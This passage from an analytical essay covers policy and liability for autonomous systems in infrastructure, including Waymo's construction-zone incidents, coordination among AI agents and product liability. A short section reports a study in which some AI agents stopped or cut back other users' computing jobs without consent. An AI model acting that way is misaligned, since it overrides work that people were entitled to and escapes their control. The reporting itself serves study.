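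But wet leaves might reduce the braking to 0.7 metres per second every second. The train would then need about 286 metres to stop and would pass the signal by 86 metres. The proof would still be valid, but only for a dry track. Engineers could assume the worst braking at all times, but trains would then have to run more slowly even on dry days.

Manual fallback can fail when one fault affects many systems at once. A water company might have 40 pumping stations run by the same AI, and two operators on each shift who can each run four stations by hand. That is enough staff if one station fails. After a faulty software update, all 40 might need an operator at once, and 32 wouldn't have one. The company could reduce the risk by updating a few stations first, or by having conventional controls take over until an operator is free.

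Sharma and Pursiainen would allow more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. They also point out that stress and too much information impair people's judgement in a crisis, when a fallback matters most. For vehicles, the usual fallback is a "minimal risk condition", such as stopping at the roadside. A stopped car is fairly safe on a quiet street but may be a serious hazard in the fast lane of a freeway.

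California approves driverless vehicles in stages. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a manufacturer must first test them for 50,000 miles with a driver aboard, across the conditions in which it intends to operate. It must then complete another 50,000 miles without a driver before it can open a service. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the DMV will review the manufacturer's safety case and may consult outside experts.

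A 50,000-mile stage may include few unusual situations. If a car met one closed lane per 1,000 miles of freeway, it would meet about 50 in a stage. Even if it handled all 50 correctly, its failure rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for tests of a shutdown system. To be 95 per cent confident that the car fails at fewer than one closure in 100, the manufacturer would need about 300 closures without a mistake, or 300,000 miles. A better rule would count closures instead of miles, and manufacturers could then set up some closures on a test track.

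### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Fox News. California had not yet adopted its current rules. Waymo later told the federal regulator that its cars had driven into roadworks (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). On six occasions in April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

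Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents. In June it recalled all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. It began updating their software on the 16th and started returning to freeways on the 25th. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, slow down near them and give them more weight relative to other hazards.

The last of these changes concerned priorities. In its report, Waymo attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise a construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. A car that detects both a row of cones and a lorry drifting towards it has to rank the two dangers, much as the grid system ranks wasted wind and power cuts. The report doesn't include the weights Waymo used before or after the fix.

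The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one case, on 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that on 6 November a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on another freeway, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

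On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Later that month it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes, and by 30 November it still had no permanent fix.

Waymo's operating limits specified types of road, so they allowed cars on freeways even when a lane was closed. The danger came from this kind of temporary change. Each car had to recognise the change using the same software that was making the mistake, so a rule against entering construction zones can't help if the car doesn't recognise the zone.

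Information from outside the car could break this circularity. In June Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones in advance. The US Department of Transportation has developed a common data format for road authorities to publish their closures, and a permit could require companies to use such data wherever it exists. Such data wouldn't help when a crew puts out cones an hour early or a police officer slows traffic after a crash.

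In an emergency, California officials can also order a company to make its vehicles leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This could keep driverless cars away from a wildfire. But at 65 miles an hour, a car covers more than two miles in two minutes, so the order could come too late for a car approaching an unexpected closure.

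The case also shows that what regulators monitor affects which problems they catch. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn incidents, so a regulator that counted only crashes would have found nothing wrong. The DMV acted because it treated each entry into a construction zone as a warning.

Even so, the incident counts don't show whether the June update helped. There were at least 13 entries in April and May and 11 incidents in the autumn, but neither count includes the closures that Waymo's cars avoided. If the cars met ten times as many closures in the autumn, the software had improved a great deal, but if they met half as many, it had got worse. The DMV should ask Waymo how many closures its cars met in each period, as well as how many they entered.

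Waymo's school-bus recall is another reason to keep monitoring after a fix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had finished signalling. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall's update had failed, since most of the violations under investigation happened after it.

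Waymo has a reasonable argument against a long ban. It says its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, and some of its passengers will now travel by freeway with a human driver instead. But an average over all journeys can hide a high risk to a small group. Road workers stand beside live traffic with little protection, and they bear most of the danger when a car enters a closure at speed.

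The ban was also fairly moderate. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. In effect, the DMV sent it back one or two stages for one type of road. To return, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV hasn't set a numerical standard for reliability, and handling 300 closures without a mistake would be a sensible minimum.

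Hintze and Dunn suggest that regulators can often control AI in ways that they can't control people, and the case supports them in one respect. Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet between 16 and 29 June, whereas a state couldn't retrain every human driver in a fortnight. But identical software can also give every car the same fault. Waymo reported in June that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

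### Who waits at a junction?

Each Waymo car operated under one company's permit. Hintze and Dunn are more concerned about roads where cars from several companies must interact, and use a junction as their example.

Self-driving cars that can't communicate have to leave large gaps because each has to predict what the others will do. In 2004, the computer scientists Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed that cars reserve a path through a junction before entering it. An approaching car would send its expected arrival time and speed to a computer at the junction. The computer would simulate the car's path and approve the request if no other car had reserved the same space at the same moment. Otherwise, the car would slow down and send another request.

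Suppose each car occupies the crossing for two seconds and leaves a two-second gap for safety. Then 900 cars can cross in an hour. Cutting the gap to half a second through reservations would raise that to 1,440. Shorter queues would save fuel, though easier journeys might attract more traffic and use up some of the savings.

Not every car benefits from the improvement. The junction's computer might send one car a request to wait three seconds so that five others can pass without braking and save four seconds each, for a net saving of 17 seconds. A company that advertises its cars' short journey times would have an incentive to program them to report false arrival times or ignore requests to wait.

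The junction's computer also needs an objective function, which raises the same political question as the grid's. If it maximises only the number of cars per hour, it could keep a driver on a quiet side road waiting indefinitely while traffic flows on the main road, so someone has to decide how long a wait is acceptable.

### The public goods game

Economists study this kind of conflict with the public goods game. In a version with four AI systems, each has one unit and can put it into a common pot or keep it. The organiser doubles the pot and shares it equally among all four, including any that kept their unit.

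If all four contribute, the pot grows from 4 to 8, and each receives 2 for the 1 it put in, a net gain of 1. If one keeps its unit, the pot grows from 3 to 6, and each receives 1.5. The defector gains 1.5 because it contributed nothing, while the other three gain only 0.5 each. If nobody contributes, nobody gains.

Whatever the others do, a system gets back only half of each unit it contributes. A system that maximises its own gain will therefore keep its unit, and four such systems will gain nothing. Contributing corresponds to waiting one's turn at the junction.

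Regulators can change the payoffs in this game with a fine. A fine of 0.6 for keeping the unit would reduce the lone defector's gain to 0.9, less than the 1 it would get by contributing. If regulators catch only half of all defectors, the fine has to be more than 1 to have the same effect on average. Such fines influence companies more than software, because a car whose training ended last year won't behave differently under a new fine until its manufacturer changes the software.

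The other method is to change the system's objective. Each contribution leaves the contributor half a unit worse off overall and gives the other three half a unit each, or 1.5 in total. So a system will contribute if its objective values a gain to the others at more than a third of an equal gain to itself. Nobody can adjust a human driver's concern for other drivers in this way, which is why Hintze and Dunn see an opportunity as well as a danger. They also warn that remedies designed for selfish people may not suit AI systems, whose goals are less clear.

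### When agents don't compete but still fail

The game assumes that players know what they want and act on it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when AI agents work for different people who share a scarce resource. It used up to five recent language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 simulated scenarios, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario. In one arrangement, a single coordinator agent served everyone. In the others, each user had a separate agent, with or without the ability to message the other agents.

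In the first of four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers wanted their code merged before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to move a routine appointment and rebook the displaced patient. In the last, groups of friends or travellers shared a food order or a booking.

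The table shows the average results for two of Anthropic's models, with Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second.

| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Code deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
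| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met this request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Selfishness explains only part of this. In the computing setting, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents sometimes missed the deadline for a patient whose details had arrived over several calls. In 80 per cent of those cases, one of the agents had all the relevant facts by the end. In the group orders, users' agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid without having read it.

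Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value overall, so a regulator who looked only at total value would favour the agents that overrode other people's work.

Fines would do little about unread messages, but changing the shared system or its procedures helped a great deal. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of the Opus 5 runs met the request, compared with 46 per cent when they changed nothing. At the clinic, clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from any caller raised the Opus 5 teams' score from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's. More communication didn't always help. The Opus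 5 teams at the clinic could all read shared patient notes, and they did worse when they could also message each other directly.

None of the settings was a power grid or a road, and language models that book appointments may coordinate quite differently from software that controls pumps. The coordinator also had the advantage of receiving every user's request, which is rare in infrastructure. Competing energy companies wouldn't willingly give their plans to one agent, and if they did, its failure would affect them all. The results are good evidence that a system can pass its own tests and still perform badly alongside other systems, but weaker evidence of how large the loss would be on a grid.

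### Four batteries on one cable

Suppose four companies each own a battery on the same power cable. Each has a licence to charge at up to 3 megawatts, and the cable can carry 10. Their AI systems use similar price forecasts, so all four batteries start charging when power becomes cheap at two in the morning. Together they draw 12 megawatts, and the cable's protection disconnects them even though every company has complied with its licence.

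A licence can still include some rules that help. Since 2022, Britain has required new home and workplace car chargers to be able to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, so that thousands don't switch on in the same second. Each charger can do this without information about the others. But a random delay only makes the jump in demand less sudden. The four batteries would charge for hours, so they would still overload the cable a few minutes later.

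The regulator could lower each battery's limit to 2.5 megawatts. This would be safe, but three-quarters of the cable's capacity would go unused whenever only one battery was charging. To use the full capacity, someone has to know what all four batteries are doing and divide the 10 megawatts among them. That job belongs to the company that runs the cable, which should have the authority to limit the total and enforce rules for sharing it.

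One operator's licence can't control how many other systems join the network, what their objectives are, or whether they all bought the same forecasting model. Roads are harder still to regulate because nobody directs all the traffic in real time. The DMV could require companies to test their cars against one another before they share a freeway, but four companies make six pairs and ten make 45, and companies could have to repeat tests after each software update. It would be cheaper to write one set of rules for merging, yielding and sharing closure data, and test every company's cars against them.

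## Who answers when an autonomous system causes harm?

Limits, tests and monitoring won't prevent every accident, and after one happens somebody has to pay. Suppose an autonomous excavator is digging a trench one metre deep beside a new railway in England. The gas company's drawing shows a main nearby but not its depth. The excavator's software used to stop digging wherever a depth was missing, but on Monday night the operator installs an update that makes it assume a depth of 1.2 metres. The main is 0.7 metres down, and on Tuesday the bucket cuts it open.

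The gas catches fire and burns a passing cyclist. The gas company has to repair its main, a bakery down the road can't light its ovens for a week, and work on the railway stops for three weeks.

If an autonomous excavator causes harm on a railway project, five companies might have to pay. The project owner commissioned the railway, and the main contractor runs the site. The equipment operator, a subcontractor, supplies the excavator and has one employee watching several such machines from a cabin. The AI developer wrote the software, and an integrator fitted it to an ordinary excavator.

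### What a claimant has to prove

There are three main kinds of claim. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. In contract, a company that breaks a promise must compensate the other party, often even if it was not careless. In product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, without proof of carelessness.

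| Defendant | Negligence | Contract | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project owner | It chose an unfit contractor, or passed on records it should have known were wrong | The contractor shows that the owner had accepted the risk of bad records | None, unless the owner made the system |
| Main contractor | It let the machine dig without a proper survey | The owner shows that the work was late | None, unless the contractor made the system |
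| Equipment operator | It installed the update without checking what had changed | The main contractor shows a breach of the subcontract | None, unless the operator made the system |
| Integrator | It fitted or tested the system carelessly | Its customer shows that the machine didn't meet the specification | The finished machine was defective |
| AI developer | It released the update without reasonable tests | Its customer shows a breach of the software licence | The software was defective |

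The main contractor is probably the easiest party to sue for negligence. Under British safety guidance, crews should search with a detector and dig trial holes by hand rather than rely on drawings alone. A contractor that skipped these steps near a buried main of unknown depth was careless, whether a person or an autonomous system controlled the excavator.

The cases against the equipment operator and the developer depend on what each knew about the update. If the release notes described the new assumption and the operator didn't read them, the operator was careless. If the notes mentioned only "performance improvements", the cyclist has a stronger case against the developer, but would have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested the update on drawings with missing depths.

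The bakery will probably get nothing from any of them. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a cable with a power shovel and stopped a factory for more than 14 hours. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit on batches it couldn't make while the power was off. English courts apply this rule whether a person or a program controls the shovel. It matters even more for AI that runs a power grid, because much of the cost of a power cut is lost business.

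The AI makes the least difference in contract claims. Under NEC4, a main contractor is responsible for subcontracted work as if it had done the work itself. The owner can claim any agreed damages for delay without showing why the excavator dug where it did. The contractor's best defence would be that the contract made the missing depth the owner's risk.

### When a driver digs on AI advice

In a second case, the excavator has a driver. The same software displays the message "safe to dig to one metre", and the driver digs and cuts the main.

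| | The machine digs by itself | A driver digs on AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who might have been careless | Whoever skipped the survey, approved the update or wrote the software | The same people, and the driver |
| When the driver's employer pays | If it ran its business carelessly | Also if the driver was careless, however well it ran its business |
| The developer's defence | The site should have checked the ground | Also that it only supplied information, and the driver chose to dig |
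| Evidence | Logs and update records | The same, and the driver's account |

The second row shows the most important change. An English employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work (vicarious liability). Gas mains often have yellow warning tape buried above them. If a driver saw the tape and kept digging, that was careless, and the employer pays. If the autonomous excavator digs through the tape, no employee was careless at that moment, and the law doesn't treat software as an employee. The cyclist has to find an earlier mistake, such as a decision to use software that nobody had tested on warning tape.

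In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended closing this gap by making a company no less accountable for harm caused by autonomous technology it uses than for harm caused by a human helper. A court could then hold the equipment operator liable if the machine failed to stop at the tape when a competent driver would have.

The gap disappears if the driver had no reason to doubt the advice. If there was no tape and the tool had always been right, the driver may not have been careless, and the cyclist again has to look for an earlier mistake. In the United States, a licensing board could still discipline the engineer who sealed the excavation plan, but that wouldn't compensate the cyclist.

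Injured employees already have better protection. A British law of 1969 treats an employer as negligent too if defective equipment injures an employee and the defect is somebody else's fault, even if nobody can identify who was at fault. So if the fire had burned one of the equipment operator's staff, that employee would have to prove that carelessness caused the defect, but not which company was careless.

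The extra defence available to developers of advisory software is stronger in product liability. In the *Krone* case of 2021, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours rather than minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could similarly argue that its program worked properly and only the information was wrong, although software is more than a column of text. The developer couldn't make that argument about software that controls a machine.

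### Software as a product in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a machine or in the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers. It still does not treat information as a product, so the *Krone* problem remains for advice.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. That is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's cabinet approved its bill only in December 2025. If a country is late, claimants there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company and would have to rely on the older national law. Britain still has its own version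 of the 1985 rules.

If the accident happened in an EU country that had adopted the new rules, and the excavator was sold there in 2027, the cyclist's claim would go like this:

1. She sues the integrator, which turned an ordinary excavator into an autonomous one, and the developer, whose software is a component of it. Either may have to pay the whole amount.
2. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for the update, in a form she can understand. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective.
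3. She has to prove a defect, meaning that the machine was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The court presumes one if the machine broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned. Missing logs can count if the law required them.
4. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works.
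5. The companies can try to rebut each presumption or prove a defence.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from software under its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. For such defects, the developer therefore can't defend itself by showing that the excavator was safe when it was sold. But it would have a better case if it had offered a correction and the equipment operator hadn't installed it.

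A manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The main remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. This defence would fail here, because a single test with a missing depth would have revealed the defect. It could succeed for a trained model that fails in one rare combination of mud, light and shadow. However, member states may remove the defence for particular types of product.

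The main contractor's failure to dig a trial hole doesn't reduce what the manufacturers owe the cyclist. The manufacturers may be able to recover part of it from the contractor under national law.

The Directive protects only individuals. The cyclist can claim for her burns and her bicycle, but the gas company can't claim for its main, and the bakery can't claim for its lost sales. Most of the property that an infrastructure failure damages belongs to companies and public bodies, which still have to prove fault or rely on a contract. The Directive also excludes damage from nuclear accidents where international conventions cover it.

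A contractor that writes software for its own machines counts as a manufacturer. A European contractor that wrote software for its tunnelling machines, as Gamuda did, would therefore face product liability as well as negligence.

If the integrator had sold the excavator in 2025, the 1985 rules would normally apply. But an update that substantially modifies a machine can make it a new product from the day of the update. A modification is substantial if it changes the machine's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also increases the danger. The excavator's update arguably met both conditions, because it made the machine guess the depth instead of stopping.

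The right to compensation normally ends ten years after a product goes on sale, and ordinary updates don't restart the period. If a railway keeps a control system for 30 years, the Directive could therefore leave the last 20 uncovered, even if the developer updates the system every month.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims easier to prove, including for companies, but it later withdrew the proposal. This left gaps in the law, and the gas company falls into one of them. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses these gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation.

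### Proposals in the United States

American claimants mostly rely on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Several proposals in Congress would change this, but none has become law.

The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The bill is about frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A small model that steers an excavator's bucket would probably fall outside the bill, but an excavator that used a leading language model to plan its work might be covered.

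The word "unintended" could also cause disputes. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers while doing an unrelated task, nobody intended the action. But the excavator was supposed to dig that trench, and only the result was unintended. The developer would say that the machine did what its customer asked, while the cyclist would say that nobody asked it to dig through a gas main. Congress could settle this by covering unintended harm as well as unintended actions.

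The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would fit the excavator better because it isn't limited to frontier models. It covers AI built into other hardware, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains, and would let injured people bring product claims in federal court. The equipment operator could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction, unless the operator was independently liable, according to Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. However, the bill defines a developer to include anyone who "owns" an AI system for their own commercial use, which, read literally, could include a contractor that bought the system.

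Other proposals differ over who should carry the burden:

- **Developers.** Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- **Developers and deployers.** A Senate discussion draft from March 2026 would require both to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
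- **Professionals who use AI.** The RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published details of their models, while doctors and lawyers who relied on AI would stay liable to their clients, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*.

The RISE Act makes some sense for advice, which a professional can check before acting, but much less for the excavator, because no professional reviewed the decision to dig.

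### The British model for driverless cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the most developed attempt to move responsibility from a human operator to a company. It lets the government authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if the vehicle can do so safely and legally without a person monitoring it and ready to step in. The safety standard must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers.

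| Role | Responsible for | Protected from |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer | How the vehicle drives itself, and whether it stays safe and legal | Nothing; it can face fines and lose its authorisation |
| User-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who could drive it | Matters such as insurance and seat belts, and taking over when the vehicle properly asks | Prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself |
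| Licensed operator, for journeys with no user-in-charge | Overseeing the journey and dealing with problems such as breakdowns | Nothing |

The authorised company must also give the government safety information and name an individual responsible for that information. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Independent inspectors will investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, without assigning blame.

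The Act's immunity concerns criminal law. The earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the developer.

The full system isn't running yet. In June 2025 the government brought forward small commercial pilots of driverless passenger services to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme, and planned to implement the rest of the Act in the second half of 2027.

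A similar law for construction machines could make one company responsible for how an excavator digs and protect the employee in the cabin, who can't watch several machines at once. That would address Green's complaint that the overseer takes the blame for a bad system. But it would change less for the companies, because British workplace safety law already places most duties on employers.

The larger difficulty is that safe digging depends on surveys and drawings that the authorised company doesn't control. Roads have common signs and markings, but records of what is underground differ from site to site. A government could limit an excavator's authorisation to ground where the main contractor has confirmed the depth of every pipe. The contractor would then be responsible for any errors in those depths, and the authorised company would be responsible if its excavator failed to use correct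 ones.

The 2018 Act's compensation scheme would be easier to copy. The site's insurer could pay the cyclist at once and seek to recover the money from the developer later. The Act also lets insurers limit their cover if the insured person fails to install a safety-critical update, and a law for excavators would need the same incentive. But it should protect an operator that delays an update for a few days to test it, since in this case the update caused the accident.

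The model suits grid control less well. A grid operator is already a licensed company that answers for the results, and there is no driver to relieve of blame. Moving responsibility to the software supplier could weaken the operator's reason to supervise the system. Having an insurer pay victims first would also be expensive. If a power cut affected a million customers and each lost £100, the insurer would owe £100 million. The independent inspectors and the duties to report safety information would transfer much better.

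### Contracts and insurance

Before a machine arrives on site, the companies involved will have agreed by contract how to divide much of the cost of any harm it causes. Britain's standard terms for hiring construction machines treat a driver supplied with the machine as working for the hirer, who is responsible for the driver's mistakes. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), an excavator driver's carelessness killed a man at a quarry. His widow won damages from the company that had supplied the machine and driver, and the standard terms let that company recover the money from the hirer.

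That clause is about people, so if software comes with the machine instead of a driver, the main contractor could argue that it never agreed to answer for the software's mistakes. Another clause makes the hirer responsible more generally for claims arising from the machine's use, so the argument might fail, but the parties would do better to settle the question in writing. The contract should say who approves updates, who can refuse them and who pays if one causes damage.

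A cap on liability can matter more than how a court divides the blame. Suppose the cyclist's claim is worth £600,000, and a court holds the developer 60 per cent responsible and the equipment operator 40 per cent. She can collect the full amount from either. If the operator pays, it should be able to recover £360,000 from the developer. But if the software licence caps such claims at £50,000, the operator ends up paying £550,000, or about 92 per cent of the claim.

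Lawmakers disagree about whether to allow contracts that shift liability between businesses. Under the EU Directive, no contract can reduce what the victim receives, but a manufacturer can agree not to recover its losses from a small software company whose component was defective. The Future of Life Institute's *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes that American states void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. That would help equipment operators, which can rarely negotiate with a large AI company, though the developer would probably raise its prices to cover the risk.

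A single insurance policy often covers a megaproject's owner, contractors and subcontractors, partly to stop them suing one another. Such policies usually leave out suppliers that don't work on the site, so the insurer could pay the cyclist and the gas company and then sue the AI developer.

Whether the policy covers the accident depends on its exclusions. Some property policies exclude a "cyber incident" and define it to include software errors as well as attacks, although they may still cover a resulting fire. In January 2026 the American company Verisk, which writes standard terms for insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI. An excavator's control model may not count as generative, but a language model that plans its work would. An owner that allows autonomous machines on its site should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers them.

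### Tracing an action to a company

None of this helps if nobody can find out whose software acted. An excavator is easy to trace because it has a serial number and an owner. Suppose instead that the old drawing had given the correct depth of 0.7 metres, and that an AI agent changed it to 1.2 metres while tidying the records. Six companies have agents that can write to the project's drawings, and the log lists only a shared account as the source of the change.

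Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose three tools for such cases:

- **Identity binding** confirms the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to a registered keeper.
- **Certification** supports claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has.
- **An agent ID** identifies one running copy of an agent and collects this information in one place.

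The ID has to refer to one copy of a model because two companies may run the same model with different instructions and permissions. With IDs, the log could record that the survey company's agent changed the depth at 2 a.m. and which model version it was using. The ID could also include the name of an insurer that had accepted responsibility for some of the agent's actions.

None of this would need to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the identities and release them when someone brought a legal claim, which would help a utility that doesn't want to reveal its suppliers. Chan and colleagues warn that people can strip identity data from a file, and that systems for agents to identify themselves to one another are still lacking. IDs are easier to require on a single project than across the whole internet, because the project's owner can refuse write access to any agent without one.

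Tracing the agent only identifies whom the cyclist could claim against. She would still have to show that the survey company was careless in letting its agent edit depths, or that the agent was defective.

### Does liability law need to change?

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that existing law falls short because no single company controls every step that leads to an accident, the machine acts faster than anyone can intervene, and the legal rules assume a sequence of human decisions. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds important gaps in the law, especially for the companies that develop the models.

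Medsker and Virmani also make a good argument for the other side, which is that people chose the system's objectives, training and permissions, so calling the machine "autonomous" doesn't show that nobody is responsible. In the excavator case, somebody decided to have the machine guess instead of stop, somebody installed the update, and somebody let the machine dig without a trial hole. Courts have long divided blame among several companies after construction accidents, and they can do the same here without a theory of machine minds.

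The excavator is an easy case, however, because the error was a simple rule that an engineer can read. Suppose a trained model had mistaken the yellow pipe for a tree root, after the contractor had surveyed the ground properly and the developer had tested the model on thousands of pipes. Everyone might have taken reasonable care, in which case the cyclist's negligence claim would fail, though it might have succeeded if a driver had made the same mistake.

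Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, would close that gap. Critics say it would discourage innovation. The Institute for Law & AI replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. But if the developer always paid the full cost, the main contractor would have less reason to take precautions such as digging trial holes.

The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempt deployers and integrators. Nuclear law does nearly the opposite. In Britain, the company that runs a nuclear site pays for nuclear damage regardless of fault, and its suppliers are generally protected from claims. Victims therefore know whom to sue, and because the company has to carry insurance, they can expect to be paid, up to a limit.

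The nuclear approach of holding the operator liable is the better starting point for construction sites, provided the operator can recover money from a developer at fault. The equipment operator is easy to identify, can buy insurance and decides when to install an update. It should have to pay the cyclist whenever a competent driver would have avoided the main, just as it would if one of its employees had been driving.
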